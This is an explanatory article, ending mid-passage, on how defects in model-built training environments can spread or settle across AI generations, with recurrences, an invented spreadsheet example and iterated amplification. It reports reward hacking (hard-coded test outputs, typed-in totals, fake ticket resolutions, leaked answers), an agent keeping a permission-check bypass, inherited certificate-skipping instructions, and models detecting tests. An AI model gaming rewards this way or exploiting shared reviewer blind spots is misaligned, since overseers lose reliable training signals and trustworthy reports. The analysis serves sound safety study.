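# Defects in model-built training environments across successive generations of AI models

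## How a model builds the training of its successor

A training environment for a large language model consists of a task, the software in which the model attempts it, and the rule that scores the attempt. Environments became central to AI development after OpenAI trained its o1 model on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. Developers now also train models on simulated websites, spreadsheets, company databases and whole code repositories. Building these environments took a great deal of manual work at first. AI models now do much of that work, and in some cases the model that builds an environment is the direct predecessor of the model that trains in it.

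When a model builds the training environments for its successor, the process forms a loop. The builder is the model that writes or revises environments. The solver is the model that trains on them, and it may become the next builder. A generation is one full turn of the loop, from a set of environments to a trained solver that writes the next set. A single experiment can include several much smaller cycles of task-writing and training, called rounds. Flaws can pass from one generation to the next. A model that earned reward by cheating may go on to write tasks that reward cheating. It may also be better than its predecessor at spotting such tasks, because it has learned how the cheat works.

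### Learning from scored attempts

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts at tasks. The model receives a task, such as fixing a bug in a program, and attempts it, which can involve reading files, running commands and editing code over many steps. A verifier then scores the attempt, and this score is the reward. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that carry out digital work, lists programs, humans and judging models as possible verifiers. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the steps in high-scoring attempts become more likely.

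Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and environment companies for the research institute Epoch AI, explain that a task's difficulty matters because some algorithms learn by comparing several attempts at the same task. Suppose four attempts earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25, so the success is 0.75 above average and each failure is 0.25 below. The update then makes the successful attempt more likely and the failed ones less likely. If all four attempts fail, or all four succeed, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing. Several interviewees therefore wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3 percent.

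The update depends on the reward alone. If the one success in four was a cheat, the algorithm strengthens the cheat.

### What a builder does

The model that builds a training environment has to devise a task, write the software the task takes place in, write the verifier and discard results that do not work. In *Agent World Model* (2026), a language model starts from a short scenario and proposes ten things a user might want done. It then infers the smallest database that makes those tasks possible. For example, a task about cancelling an order requires a table of orders with a status column. The model fills the database with suitable records, then writes the tools an agent can use and the code that checks the outcome. Environments that fail go through a correction loop. During training, a judging model assigns the reward using evidence from the checking code.

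In *ReSyn* (2026), a model writes each environment as a pair of programs, one to generate puzzles and one to check answers, so verification doesn't need a judge. Training in these environments improved the starting model's result on a reasoning benchmark by 14 percent in relative terms, compared with 4 percent for a variant without the code or the verifier.

*AutoGym* (2026) criticises systems that write a task before establishing whether it has a checkable solution. These systems then need expensive human annotation or a judging model to infer the right answer, and judging models favour answers for their position or length and score inconsistently. AutoGym fixes the solution path first and writes the task around it. In *Envs-FORGE* (2026), a model rewrites the instruction, files, reference solution, tests and container (the sealed software package in which the task runs) together, and a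 task enters training only if its reference solution earns full reward. This filter is sensible, but it does not check whether incorrect work can also pass.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, gives the fullest account of a production pipeline. For coding tasks, one agent checks whether a software project can run in a container and whether a program can verify work on it. That agent then picks a starting point in the project's history and specifies which tests must change from failing to passing and which must keep passing. Another agent installs the dependencies, writes the test code and the task description, and removes traces that could leak the solution. Several more agents attempt the task. An inspecting agent then reviews the environment and these attempts, looking for factual errors, mismatches between the description and the tests, and openings for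 cheating. If it finds any, a repair agent makes changes and the task goes back for verification.

DeepSeek also trains its model to get better at building training tasks, rewarding it for the difficulty and correctness of the tasks it constructs. Building environments is therefore itself a task with a verifier. If the correctness score misses a flaw, training does not discourage the model from introducing it. DeepSeek describes the model's ability to construct its own training tasks as "far from perfect".

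### How far developers use models for this

DeepSeek credits essentially all the gains it observed in this stage of V4.1-Flash's training to better synthesized data and environments, and says it introduced no new training algorithm. So model-built environments are a main input to training, at least at DeepSeek.

The most literal example comes from Cursor, which makes a code editor and a family of coding models named Composer. In *Bootstrapping Composer with autoinstall*, Jain, Warner and Zhai explain that Composer 1.5 set up environments for training Composer 2. One agent explores a code repository and proposes ten commands that should work if the installation is right, with a description of the expected output. A separate agent gets three of those commands and tries to make them run. It creates stand-ins for whatever is missing, including placeholder images, fake database tables and, in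 one blockchain project, a mock user. After five failed tries, the system discards the environment. Composer 2 scored 61.7 percent on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark that includes setting up developer environments, against 47.9 percent for Composer 1.5, so Cursor expects it to be better at installation. Jain and colleagues do not describe Composer choosing the coding problems or writing their final tests.

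People still did much of the work of building training environments at the start of 2026. Kourabi and Patel (2026) reported in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, that humans wrote most grading rubrics and that laboratories hired contractors from finance, medicine and law to define tasks. They expected laboratories to automate the building of coding tasks, following a public pipeline that started from 450,000 proposed code changes, had a language model write the installation instructions, and kept 21,336 tasks. Barber and Denain's interviewees said most tasks cost $200 to $2,000.

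In *AI is now building AI*, Raj reports an estimate by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February 2026. "Leads" means that Claude does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The increase suggests that models are also building more of the training environments, but environment-building is only part of this work and the estimate does not isolate it. It remains unclear how much of any leading developer's curriculum (the whole set of environments for one model, with the proportion of each kind of task) was written by a model. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, makes the joint evolution of agents and environments one of its research questions.

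### Four kinds of defect

An exploit is a way to earn reward without doing the intended task, and reward hacking is a model's use of one. *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, by Auriel W, who has worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models, describes a coding environment whose reward depends only on whether the tests pass. The agent reads the tests and hard-codes the expected outputs. In her customer-support example, the reward depends on the ticket's status, so the agent learns to click "resolve" while the customer still has the problem. Exploits can also exist outside the verifier, the part of the environment that scores the agent's work. DeepSeek caught its agents getting leaked answers from a service that supplies software packages.

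A broken task is one that correct work cannot pass. The tests may check for something the instructions never mention, or a button the task requires may do nothing. Such tasks are common in unfiltered output. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) reports that only 48.6 percent of the tasks in raw model-written web environments had a workable path to completion. A broken task by itself mostly wastes computing time, because every attempt scores zero. It does more damage when it also contains an exploit, because training then rewards only the attempts that cheat.

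In a misconfiguration, the task and its verifier may both be sound, but the system around them does something nobody intended. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, in a fraction of its training runs. Anthropic avoids this because it could teach a model to hide its actual reasoning, and the discovery was one reason for the company's month-long freeze on changes to its environments in April 2026. Auriel W describes two more ordinary cases, a simulated sales database that returns stale records and a simulator that carries leftover state from one attempt into the next, so that the model is rewarded or penalized for things it did not do.

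A curriculum has a skewed task distribution when it over-represents some kinds of task and omits others that matter. Auriel W gives the example of mock data with perfect formatting, whereas real data has typos and missing fields. Filters can cause the same problem. Cursor's rule of giving up after five tries presumably removes awkward projects more often than tidy ones, and DeepSeek's pipeline admits only projects that a program can verify. Inspecting environments one at a time will not reveal this defect, because each one that survives may be flawless.

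### How a defect reaches the next generation

The simplest route is for developers to reuse training material from one model to the next. Kourabi and Patel report that replicas of websites cost about $20,000 each and that laboratories buy them once and reuse them for later models. Developers also train on logs from earlier runs. A flawed environment can therefore affect later models even if no earlier model learned anything bad from it. Reuse also gives developers another chance to catch the flaw. DeepSeek re-audits a task each time it enters a new training run, using the new attempts as evidence, and a stronger model may find an exploit that a weaker one missed.

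A defect can also pass to the next generation through the habits a model learns in training. A model rewarded for treating passing tests as the whole job may write tests that check too little when it builds environments for its successor. This is a hypothesis, and it requires habits from solving tasks to carry over into writing them. A model that has learned an exploit well could instead write verifiers that block it.

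The number of defects that reach training also depends on whether the checkers make the same mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that a builder's self-test misses 20 percent of defects and a reviewing model also misses 20 percent. If their mistakes are independent, 4 percent of defects get past both, and the catch rate, the share of defects found and fixed before training, is 96 percent. If the reviewer is a copy of the builder and misses the same defects, the catch rate stays at 80 percent. Human review helps only where people act on what the monitors flag, and Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

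The last route is the builder's choice of which tasks to write. If the builder never writes a certain kind of task, there are no failed attempts or suspicious logs for a reviewer to flag. The next model gets no practice at that kind of task and may be less likely to think of it when it builds environments itself. DeepSeek partly addresses this by drawing tasks from the sessions and failure reports of its employees and outside partners. These come from outside the loop, but they are skewed toward the work those people do.

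### An invented example: the spreadsheet task

Every name and number in this example is invented. Model A builds a curriculum of 1,000 spreadsheet tasks for model B. The developer wants 600 tasks that end in a single figure and 400 that do not, such as tidying a layout or explaining a discrepancy, and A supplies that mix. In one task, a workbook of quarterly sales has three broken formulas, and after a correct repair the total reads 48,200. The verifier checks only that cell, so a solver earns full reward whether it repairs the formulas or types 48,200 into the cell. Typing the number is quicker and always passes. Ten of the 1,000 tasks have this weakness.

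In the first version of the example, B trains on the curriculum and picks up the habit of typing in totals. B then builds the training set for model C. It keeps the ten old tasks and writes thirty more in the same style, covering invoices, payrolls and budgets. A copy of B reviews the tasks by running the reference solutions and approves them because the totals are right. B also finds tasks with a single final figure easier to check, so it writes 750 of those and only 250 without one. C trains on this set and builds the next one for model D, in which 120 tasks have the weak verifier and only 100 of the 1,000 lack a single final figure. After training on it, D is very good at making totals look right.

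The second scenario starts from the same ten tasks, but B audits old environments before reusing them. It finds attempts that earned full reward with all three formulas still broken, and rewrites the verifier. The new verifier adds 100 to one sales figure in the finished workbook, recalculates, and checks that the total becomes 48,300. A typed-in total stays at 48,200 and fails. B adds this check to all its single-figure tasks. In three of them, however, the total properly rounds to the nearest thousand, so the check fails correct work. C finds and fixes those three but introduces two new mistakes. The number of defects has fallen from ten to three to two. B's repair does not change how tasks are chosen, so the mix can still drift toward single-figure tasks as before.

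### The question, stated exactly

Two quantities need tracking. Let $N_g$ be the number of environments in generation $g$ and $D_g$ the number that contain an exploit, a broken task or a misconfiguration. The defective share is

$$p_g = \frac{D_g}{N_g}.$$

For the task mix, let $t_k$ be the intended share of task kind $k$ and $c_{g,k}$ its actual share in generation $g$. A standard measure of the gap is the total variation distance,

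$$d_g = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k \left|c_{g,k} - t_k\right|,$$

which is 0 when the mix is as intended and 1 when the two mixes have no kind of task in common. In the first telling, $p_g$ goes from 1 to 4 to 12 percent and $d_g$ from 0 to 0.15 to 0.30. In the second, $p_g$ falls to 0.2 percent while $d_g$ can follow the same rising path. The question is whether $p_g$ and $d_g$ rise, settle or fall as generations pass, and the answer for one need not be the answer for the other. A short recurrence can describe the growth of defects once one knows how many new ones each uncaught defect causes.

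The share of defects can also fall while the count rises. If one generation has ten defects among 1,000 environments and the next has fifty among 10,000, the count rises fivefold but the share halves. The share is the better guide to what a typical training step rewards, although a rare exploit that every attempt finds can matter more than a common one that no attempt finds. Nobody observes $D_g$ directly, and developers have only a count of flagged defects. That count goes up when inspection improves, even if the environments are getting better, so a fair comparison requires the same inspection, from outside the loop, for every generation.

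## Calculations of how errors grow or settle over generations

No one has yet followed a line of model-built environments for ten generations, so predictions of what would happen to their defects start with calculations. These calculations rely on numbers that nobody has measured, so they make poor forecasts. They are more useful for showing which factors determine whether defects grow or settle.

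### Clark's calculation

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the simplest version of this calculation in May 2026 in *Automating AI Research*, an issue of his newsletter. He imagines an alignment technique, a method for making a model behave as its developers intend, that is 99.9 percent accurate each time one generation applies it to the next. After $n$ generations the accuracy is $0.999^n$, or 95.1 percent after 50 generations and 60.6 percent after 500. Clark concludes that things can go wrong quickly unless a technique is "100% accurate" and there is a theoretical reason to expect it to stay accurate for smarter systems. If the technique is 99 percent accurate per generation, accuracy falls to about 60 percent after only 50 generations.

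The calculation assumes a constant error rate, independent errors, and no repair. The constant rate is a guess. Later models may apply the technique better or, as Clark worries, may become too capable for it to work on them.

If each of 500 generations has a 0.1 percent chance of failure and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 39 percent. Without independence, that chance could be much lower but only a little higher. It would be 0.1 percent if the failures all happened together, and it can never exceed 50 percent, the sum of the separate chances.

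Repair changes the result completely. Let $x$ be the probability that the line of models has gone wrong, $\varepsilon$ the chance that a sound line goes wrong in a given generation, and $r$ the chance that somebody repairs one that has. Then

$$x_{g+1} = (1-r)\,x_g + \varepsilon\,(1-x_g),$$

and $x$ settles at $\varepsilon/(\varepsilon + r)$. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1 percent and no repair, this is 100 percent, the eventual ruin in Clark's calculation. With a 1 percent chance of repair per generation it is 9 percent, and with a 10 percent chance it is 1 percent.

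### Defects that cause further defects

A curriculum has thousands of training environments, and one flawed environment can lead to several more, as when ten weak verifiers became forty in the invented spreadsheet example. A calculation that treats a line of models as either sound or broken is therefore too coarse for training environments.

A short recurrence captures this. As before, $p_g$ is the share of environments in generation $g$ that contain a defect. Let $b$ be the share of new defects that get past the checks, whatever the previous curriculum looked like. Let $a$ be the number of defects that each old one would cause in the next curriculum if nobody checked, counting the old one itself if the developer reuses it. Let $c$ be the catch rate. If the curriculum stays the same size, then

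$$p_{g+1} = b + m\,p_g, \qquad m = a(1-c).$$

The carry-over factor $m$ is the average number of uncaught defects that each defect in the current curriculum causes in the next one. In the spreadsheet example, $m$ was 4 in one generation and 3 in the next.

The table uses $b = 5\%$, $a = 2$ and a starting share of $5\%$. These values are illustrative, and no study has measured $a$ for a real curriculum.

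| Catch rate $c$ | Carry-over factor $m$ | Defective share over five generations | Long-run share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.4 | 5, 7, 8, 8, 8% | 8% |
| 60% | 0.8 | 5, 9, 12, 15, 17% | 25% |
| 50% | 1.0 | 5, 10, 15, 20, 25% | keeps rising |
| 40% | 1.2 | 5, 11, 18, 27, 37% | keeps rising, ever faster |

When $m$ is below 1, the share settles where the defects carried over plus the new ones equal the present stock, so $p = b + mp$ and therefore $p = b/(1-m)$. If each defect would cause two others without any checking, a 60 percent catch rate still leaves the curriculum with five times the defects it started with. When $m$ is 1 or more, the share has no level at which it settles. To keep $m$ below 1, the catch rate must exceed $1 - 1/a$, which is 50 percent if each defect would cause two others and 90 percent if it would cause ten. A habit that a builder applies to every task it writes is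 therefore far harder to contain than an isolated slip.

The two middle cases would also be hard to tell apart at first. After one generation, the defective share is 9 percent at a catch rate of 60 percent and 10 percent at a catch rate of 50 percent, and inspecting a modest sample could easily fail to reveal that difference.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar threshold for capability gains. His recursive reproduction number is the ratio of how strongly an improvement in AI raises later research productivity to how quickly further progress gets harder. Above 1, small gains amplify from one development cycle to the next, and below 1 they fade. A system just above the threshold may look like ordinary progress for a while, and a fast-moving system may still be below it. The model describes how improvements spread, so it is not evidence that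 defects do the same. The mathematics of the threshold also applies to defects, though, including his result that several developers can be jointly above it while each is below it alone. Suppose each defect at either of two developers causes 0.7 defects in that developer's next curriculum and another 0.5 in the other's, perhaps through a shared supplier of environments. Defects then grow by 20 percent per generation at both, although each developer's own factor is only 0.7.

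### Where the recurrence fails

With $m = 1.2$ the formula gives a defective share of 104 percent after eight generations, which is impossible. As defects become common, new ones increasingly land on environments that already have one. If they land at random, the share with at least one defect is instead

$$p_{g+1} = 1 - e^{-(b + m p_g)}.$$

With the same starting numbers, the runaway case now levels off at about 44 percent, and the case with $m = 0.8$ levels off at 17 percent instead of 25. So "growth without limit" means growth to a high plateau, where a large part of the reward comes from flawed environments.

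The catch rate also changes as models improve. If it rises from 40 to 50, 60 and then 70 percent over four successive handovers while the other numbers stay fixed, the defective share over the five generations is 5, 11, 16, 18 and 16 percent. A developer would see defects accumulating in the second or third generation and being corrected in the fifth. But stronger builders may write exploits that are harder to find, which would lower $c$, or reuse their own habits across more tasks, which would raise $a$.

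Changing $c$ also changes $b$, because the same checks catch new defects and inherited ones. If $b$ is 5 percent at a catch rate of 60 percent, the builder produces new defects at a rate of 12.5 percent before checking. At a catch rate of 40 percent, 7.5 percent would get through, and the share would rise from 5 percent to 14, 24, 36 and 51 percent, well above the last row of the table.

### Random errors and shared blind spots

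Developers could try to raise the catch rate by checking each environment many times, but how well this works depends on why the checks fail. Lu (2026) proves a theorem in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* that separates two cases.

Consider a checker with some randomness, such as a judging model that can give different verdicts on the same answer. The theorem requires an acceptance gap: for every possible submission, the checker accepts with probability either at most 1/3 or at least 2/3. Run it $N$ times independently, with $N$ odd, and take the majority verdict. The majority can land on the wrong side only if the observed share of acceptances strays from its true probability by at least 1/6, the distance from 1/3 or 2/3 to one half. A standard inequality for sums of independent variables bounds the chance of this by

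$$e^{-2N(1/6)^2} = e^{-N/18}.$$

With 83 runs, the bound is below 1 percent.

The theorem also states that the set of accepted answers stays the same, so repetition makes the checker more consistent about the answers it already tends to accept. The spreadsheet verifier that checks only the final total accepts a typed-in 48,200 with probability 1. This satisfies the gap condition, and a thousand repetitions would accept the same cheat every time. A gap does not guarantee what Lu calls soundness, meaning that whatever the checker accepts is correct. Repeated calls to the same judging model may also fail to meet the independence condition.

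The chance of accepting a false answer also depends on how verdicts are combined. In Lu's example, a checker has a 1/4 chance of accepting a particular false answer. A majority of three runs accepts it 16 percent of the time. If one acceptance in three runs is enough, the chance rises to 58 percent, so resubmitting an environment until it passes makes the checker worse.

For environments, suppose that a fraction $s$ of defects is invisible to every copy of a reviewer, and that each copy independently misses the others with probability $q$. If any copy can raise the alarm, $N$ copies together miss

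$$s + (1-s)\,q^N.$$

With $s$ at 10 percent and $q$ at 20 percent, one reviewer misses 28 percent of defects, two together miss 14 percent, and three together miss 11 percent. Adding more copies of the reviewer cannot bring the miss rate below 10 percent.

The 10 percent of defects that reviewers cannot see can have a disproportionate effect, because they may have their own carry-over factor. Suppose 9 percent of a curriculum's environments have defects that reviewers can see, with a factor of 0.5, and 1 percent have defects they cannot see, with a factor of 1.5. If no new defects arise, the total over successive generations is 10, 6, 4.5, 4.5, 5.6 and 7.9 percent. The invisible defects cause the entire rise. The developer's own count includes only the visible defects, so it shrinks every generation, from 9 percent to 0.3. A developer who relied on the average carry-over factor, which starts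 at 0.6, would wrongly expect the defects to die out.

A falling number of flagged environments is weak evidence of correction when the builder and reviewer come from the same model family. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) makes the general point that if one family supplies the proposal, the target and the judgement, a rising score can reflect growing agreement rather than competence.

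More data from a biased measure does not correct the bias. In Lu's example, a proxy always reports a gain of 1 when the true change is a loss of 1, so each extra observation strengthens the wrong conclusion. A test from outside the loop can expose the error, but it becomes less reliable with reuse. Suppose a hidden test consists of one task drawn at random from 100, and each candidate model can pass only one of the 100, a different one for each candidate. The first candidate has a 1 percent chance of passing. If the developer submits 100 candidates, one is certain to pass, even though it is no better than the others.

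### Pulling a skewed task mix back

The catch rate does not apply to a skewed task distribution. What can correct the skew is an outside anchor, such as a supply of tasks that people chose. Suppose a fraction $\alpha_g$ of each new curriculum comes from outside with the intended mix, and the builder copies the previous mix for the rest. The distance $d_g$ from the intended mix then shrinks by a factor of $1-\alpha_g$ each time, so that

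$$d_g = d_0 \prod_{s<g} (1-\alpha_s).$$

Zenil and colleagues derive the same product for models that train partly on outside data. They use it to show that the distance can vanish even if the outside share falls toward zero, contrary to the common belief that the share must stay above a fixed minimum. If the share shrinks as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, a tenth of the original distance remains after nine steps, and the rest eventually vanishes. If it shrinks faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, at least half the distance always remains. Whether the distance vanishes depends on whether the outside shares add up to an unlimited total.

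The assumption that builders only copy is optimistic. In the spreadsheet example, each builder moved the mix a further 0.15 towards tasks with a single final figure. Taking half of every curriculum from outside would limit this skew but not remove it. $d_g$ would rise from 0 to 0.075 after one handover and 0.11 after two, then settle at 0.15. Without outside tasks, it reached 0.30 after two handovers.

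### Resting points that depend on the start

In a linear recurrence with $m$ below 1, the defective share settles at $b/(1-m)$ however good or bad the first curriculum is. A more realistic process may have several possible end states, and the first generation then strongly affects which one it reaches.

Du, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Safety Trade-off in AI Distillation*, study such a process. Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs, and in their chain each student becomes the next teacher. They track how well a model tells hazardous requests from ordinary ones. If $R$ is the probability that it answers an ordinary request and $S$ the probability that it refuses a hazardous one, their measure is

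$$K = \ln\frac{R}{1-R} + \ln\frac{S}{1-S}.$$

A model that treats both kinds of request alike has $K = 0$, and one that is right 85 percent of the time on each has a $K$ of about 3.5.

Two things change $K$ from one generation to the next. A student smaller than its teacher loses some of the ability, at a rate $\lambda$, and training on the teacher's outputs restores some, with a strength $\gamma$. In the simplest case, in which the student has no overall lean towards answering or refusing, their equation reduces to

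$$\frac{dK}{dg} = -\lambda K + 4\gamma \tanh\!\left(\frac{K}{4}\right).$$

The loss grows in proportion to $K$, while the restoring term levels off at $4\gamma$, so $K$ cannot grow without bound. If $\gamma$ is smaller than $\lambda$, the loss exceeds the restoring term at every positive $K$, and $K$ falls to zero from any starting value. If $\gamma$ is larger, $K$ settles at a positive value. For $\gamma = 2\lambda$, this value is about 7.7, which corresponds to being right about 98 percent of the time on both kinds of request.

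The equation is symmetric, so the same process preserves a bad trait. If the first teacher is slightly more willing to answer hazardous requests than ordinary ones, its $K$ is negative, and when $\gamma$ is larger than $\lambda$ its descendants' $K$ moves towards $-7.7$. A third regime occurs when students start with a strong lean towards answering everything or refusing everything. In part of that range, the ability fades away unless the first teacher's $K$ exceeds a threshold.

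The evidence for this mathematical model is thin. Du and colleagues checked it against data from a single AI model whose refusal threshold experimenters had varied. $K$ stayed near 3.47, with a standard deviation of 0.16, as expected if $K$ measures one underlying ability. That supports the formula linking $R$ and $S$, but it does not test how errors change over generations, and refusing requests is a different skill from building environments. Still, the mathematical model shows that a chain can retain a good or a bad starting point. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has made the related claim that an AI model whose intentions are close enough to what its overseer wants will correct itself.

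### The argument by induction

Some researchers make the hopeful case as a proof by induction. The base case is that the first model able to build its own successor is sound, meaning it does what its developers intend. The induction step is that each sound model can build and align a sound successor. If both hold, every later model is sound and people only have to align the first one. These researchers assume that the first such model will look much like today's, which they admit is a large assumption. If it does, they think the base case is nearly met, since current models mostly try to do what people ask, and researchers can work on the remaining problems using existing systems.

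The induction step is the main point of dispute. Once the chain is running, people no longer ensure that each new model is sound, so its soundness depends on how well the previous model aligns it. A builder that sincerely wants a fair test may still write one that a more capable solver can cheat. The step must also hold at every level of capability, including levels where nobody has tried it. If it holds only 99.9 percent of the time and nobody repairs the failures, the result is Clark's decline.

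Critics also question the base case. Current models may behave well because they have few opportunities to misbehave, and recent ones often detect when they are being tested, which makes their good behaviour harder to interpret.

For environments, a weaker form of the argument would be enough. Builders can introduce some defects, as long as each generation keeps the defect rate from rising above a fixed level. With $b = 5\%$ and $m = 0.8$, a curriculum with at most 25 percent defective environments always leads to another with at most 25 percent, because $5 + 0.8 \times 25 = 25$. It is hard to show that $b$ and $m$ will stay that low for builders that do not exist yet, and for the kinds of defect that no reviewer can see.

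### How a local failure becomes an inherited one

The carry-over factor is a single number and doesn't show how a defect passes from one generation to the next. Two surveys from 2026 describe the steps involved. In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) borrow three terms from evolution. A self-improving system proposes changes to itself (variation), an evaluation decides which to accept (selection), and stored material carries the accepted changes into later versions (inheritance).

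In their example, two coding agents find the same way around a permission check. One uses it once and keeps no record, so $a$ is zero for that flaw. The other saves it as a reusable skill, earns a high score with it and uses it again in later work. A model trained on records of that work may then learn the shortcut too. If the evaluation scores only whether the task got done, every selection favours the flaw. Adding a security check to the selection rule raises the catch rate where it matters most, before the skill is stored.

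Gong and colleagues list six forms of these risks: shifting priorities, accumulating errors, contaminated experience, weakening safety constraints, drifting evaluators, and transmission to descendants. Evaluator drift is the most relevant to the recurrence. If a developer revises an evaluator using outputs it previously approved, its blind spots can grow and its catch rate can fall with each round. Gong and colleagues caution that many of the studies in their survey show a failure in one model and do not establish drift across updates. Finding the same flaw in several descendants does not prove inheritance either, because they may share an outside cause.

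Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) report a clearer case of inheritance in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*. It involves Hyperagents, a system in which one agent rewrites both a task-solving agent and its own method of rewriting. Roesner and Kohno planted tasks in its benchmark that used self-signed certificates, which are digital credentials that no outside authority has vouched for. The rewriting agent then added a standing instruction to skip the certificate check that protects web connections. Successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks, even after further evolution on a clean benchmark. The clean benchmark removed the cause of the flaw but presumably gave no reward for fixing it. The flaw neither spread nor faded, which corresponds to a carry-over factor of roughly 1. However, it was in written instructions, so the experiment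 does not establish that a flaw in trained weights would last as long.

The same survey reports that task generators and solvers that train together can increasingly agree on wrong answers, which is the shared error that repetition does not remove. Pu and colleagues cite TeSearch, a search method for test suites. Its suites rejected 59.9 percent of behaviour-changing revisions to a coding agent, while the project's own tests rejected 25.3 percent. In the illustration with $a = 2$, these rates would give carry-over factors of 0.8 and 1.5, respectively.

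Existing studies cover short horizons. Pu and colleagues count 15 self-edits in one system, 20 or 40 rounds of experience in another, two training cycles in a third and 100 search iterations in Hyperagents. Only the training cycles resemble generations in which a new model learns from what an earlier one produced, and two is far fewer than the 50 or 500 generations in Clark's calculation.

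## Errors in iterated amplification

Iterated amplification is a proposed way of training AI models on questions too hard for a person to answer or check. Each version of the model helps produce the training answers for the next, so the method has the same loop as model-built environments. Researchers have argued since 2016 about whether its errors grow as the loop repeats, and their arguments help explain what makes a carry-over factor large or small.

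### The method, step by step

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a method in which a person splits a hard question into easier subquestions. Copies of the current model answer the subquestions, and the person combines their answers into one. The model then learns to predict the combined answer directly from the original question. The improved model answers subquestions better, so the person can use copies of it to tackle harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

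In their example, a person chooses between two designs for a city's public transport. The person asks copies of the model which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong, then weighs the answers. Each subquestion can be split further. The question about cost, for example, can be split into construction and maintenance costs.

At the start the model answers at random, so the person effectively works alone and the model learns to answer the simplest questions. With each later cycle it learns to answer harder ones. If every question splits into three, a model that has gone through four cycles can answer in one step a question that breaks down into 81 basic ones.

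Iterated amplification defines a good answer only by how the person splits questions and combines answers. AlphaZero, a program that learned Go and chess by training on the results of its own search, works similarly, but the rules of the game determine who won.

### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five small algorithmic tasks. The model had to follow a permutation (a fixed reshuffling of 64 items) through up to 63 repetitions, work out a variable's value from a chain of 64 assignments, add up a function over all inputs matching a pattern, find distances in a network of 64 points, and identify which tree in a forest contains a given point.

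The permutation task is a simple example of the method. To find where an item ends up after 13 repetitions of the same shuffle, the coordinator asks the model where it is after 6, asks where an item in that position would be after 6 more, and looks up the last step. A model that can handle 6 repetitions can therefore supply training answers for 13.

A hand-written program took the person's place. To call it less often, the researchers trained a second model, the human predictor, to imitate how the program splits questions and combines answers. Four processes ran at once. The first recorded the program's decisions, the second trained the predictor on them, the third used the predictor and copies of the main model to generate answers, and the fourth trained the main model on those answers.

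The main model helped produce the training answers, so they kept changing as it changed. The researchers updated the predictor throughout because the subanswers it had to react to were improving. They also generated subanswers with a running average of recent versions of the main model, which seemed to make training more stable.

The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained directly on the correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. The hand-written program had to demonstrate 6,000 to 24,000 decompositions per task, whereas direct training required tens of millions of correct examples.

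Errors built up slightly. The trained model was always a little less accurate than the combined system it imitated. The combined system was in turn a little less accurate on harder questions than the model was on the easier questions one level down, because it needed several of those easier answers to be right. In the permutation task, the loss of accuracy stayed small over five doublings of the number of repetitions.

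The design of the tasks helped limit the damage. The program could look up basic facts and always got correct answers. When it requested the next point on a route, it checked that the point was connected to the starting point, and it returned a question mark if the subanswers were inconsistent. Each level of the tree could therefore catch some errors using facts that the model did not supply.

These experiments don't show whether people can break messy real questions into subquestions, because a program did the splitting on problems chosen to allow it. The researchers could also measure errors against known answers, but the method is meant to work without them. The training questions also have to include every kind of subquestion that will come up. Christiano and colleagues chose their mix of questions to ensure this, and they note that in realistic settings it would be the designer's job.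 A missing kind of subquestion corresponds to a gap in a curriculum.

### How one wrong answer spreads

An error can occur when the coordinator splits the question badly, a copy of the model answers a subquestion wrongly, the coordinator combines the answers badly, or the next model imitates the result imperfectly.

Suppose the model gets basic questions wrong 1 percent of the time. Every harder question depends on three subquestions from the level below, and one wrong subanswer is enough to spoil it. The coordinator makes a mistake of its own in 1 percent of cases, and imitation adds another 1 percent. If all these errors are independent, the error rate at each level is

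$$e_{d+1} = 1 - (1-e_d)^3 \times 0.99 \times 0.99.$$

The middle column of the table follows this formula. In the right-hand column, three copies of the model answer each subquestion and the majority answer is used, so $e_d$ inside the bracket becomes $3e_d^2 - 2e_d^3$, the chance that at least two of the three copies are wrong.

| Level of question | Error rate, one copy per subquestion | Error rate, majority of three copies |
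|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 5% | 2% |
| 2 | 16% | 2% |
| 3 | 41% | 2% |
| 4 | 80% | 3% |

Without voting, the error rate roughly triples at each level until most answers are wrong. Voting makes it settle at about 2.6 percent, but only if it starts below about 10 percent. If it starts higher, it rises from level to level even with voting.

The right-hand column also assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful for copies of one model. Suppose all copies share a fraction $s$ of the model's wrong answers. Voting cannot remove those, so each level multiplies the error rate by at least $3s$. If $s$ is more than a third, the error rate grows with each level despite the vote.

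### Reliability amplification

In 2016 Christiano proposed a remedy of this kind, called reliability amplification. Three copies of an agent discuss a decision, and each proposes an action. Each copy then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the procedure picks at random among the proposals with the most votes.

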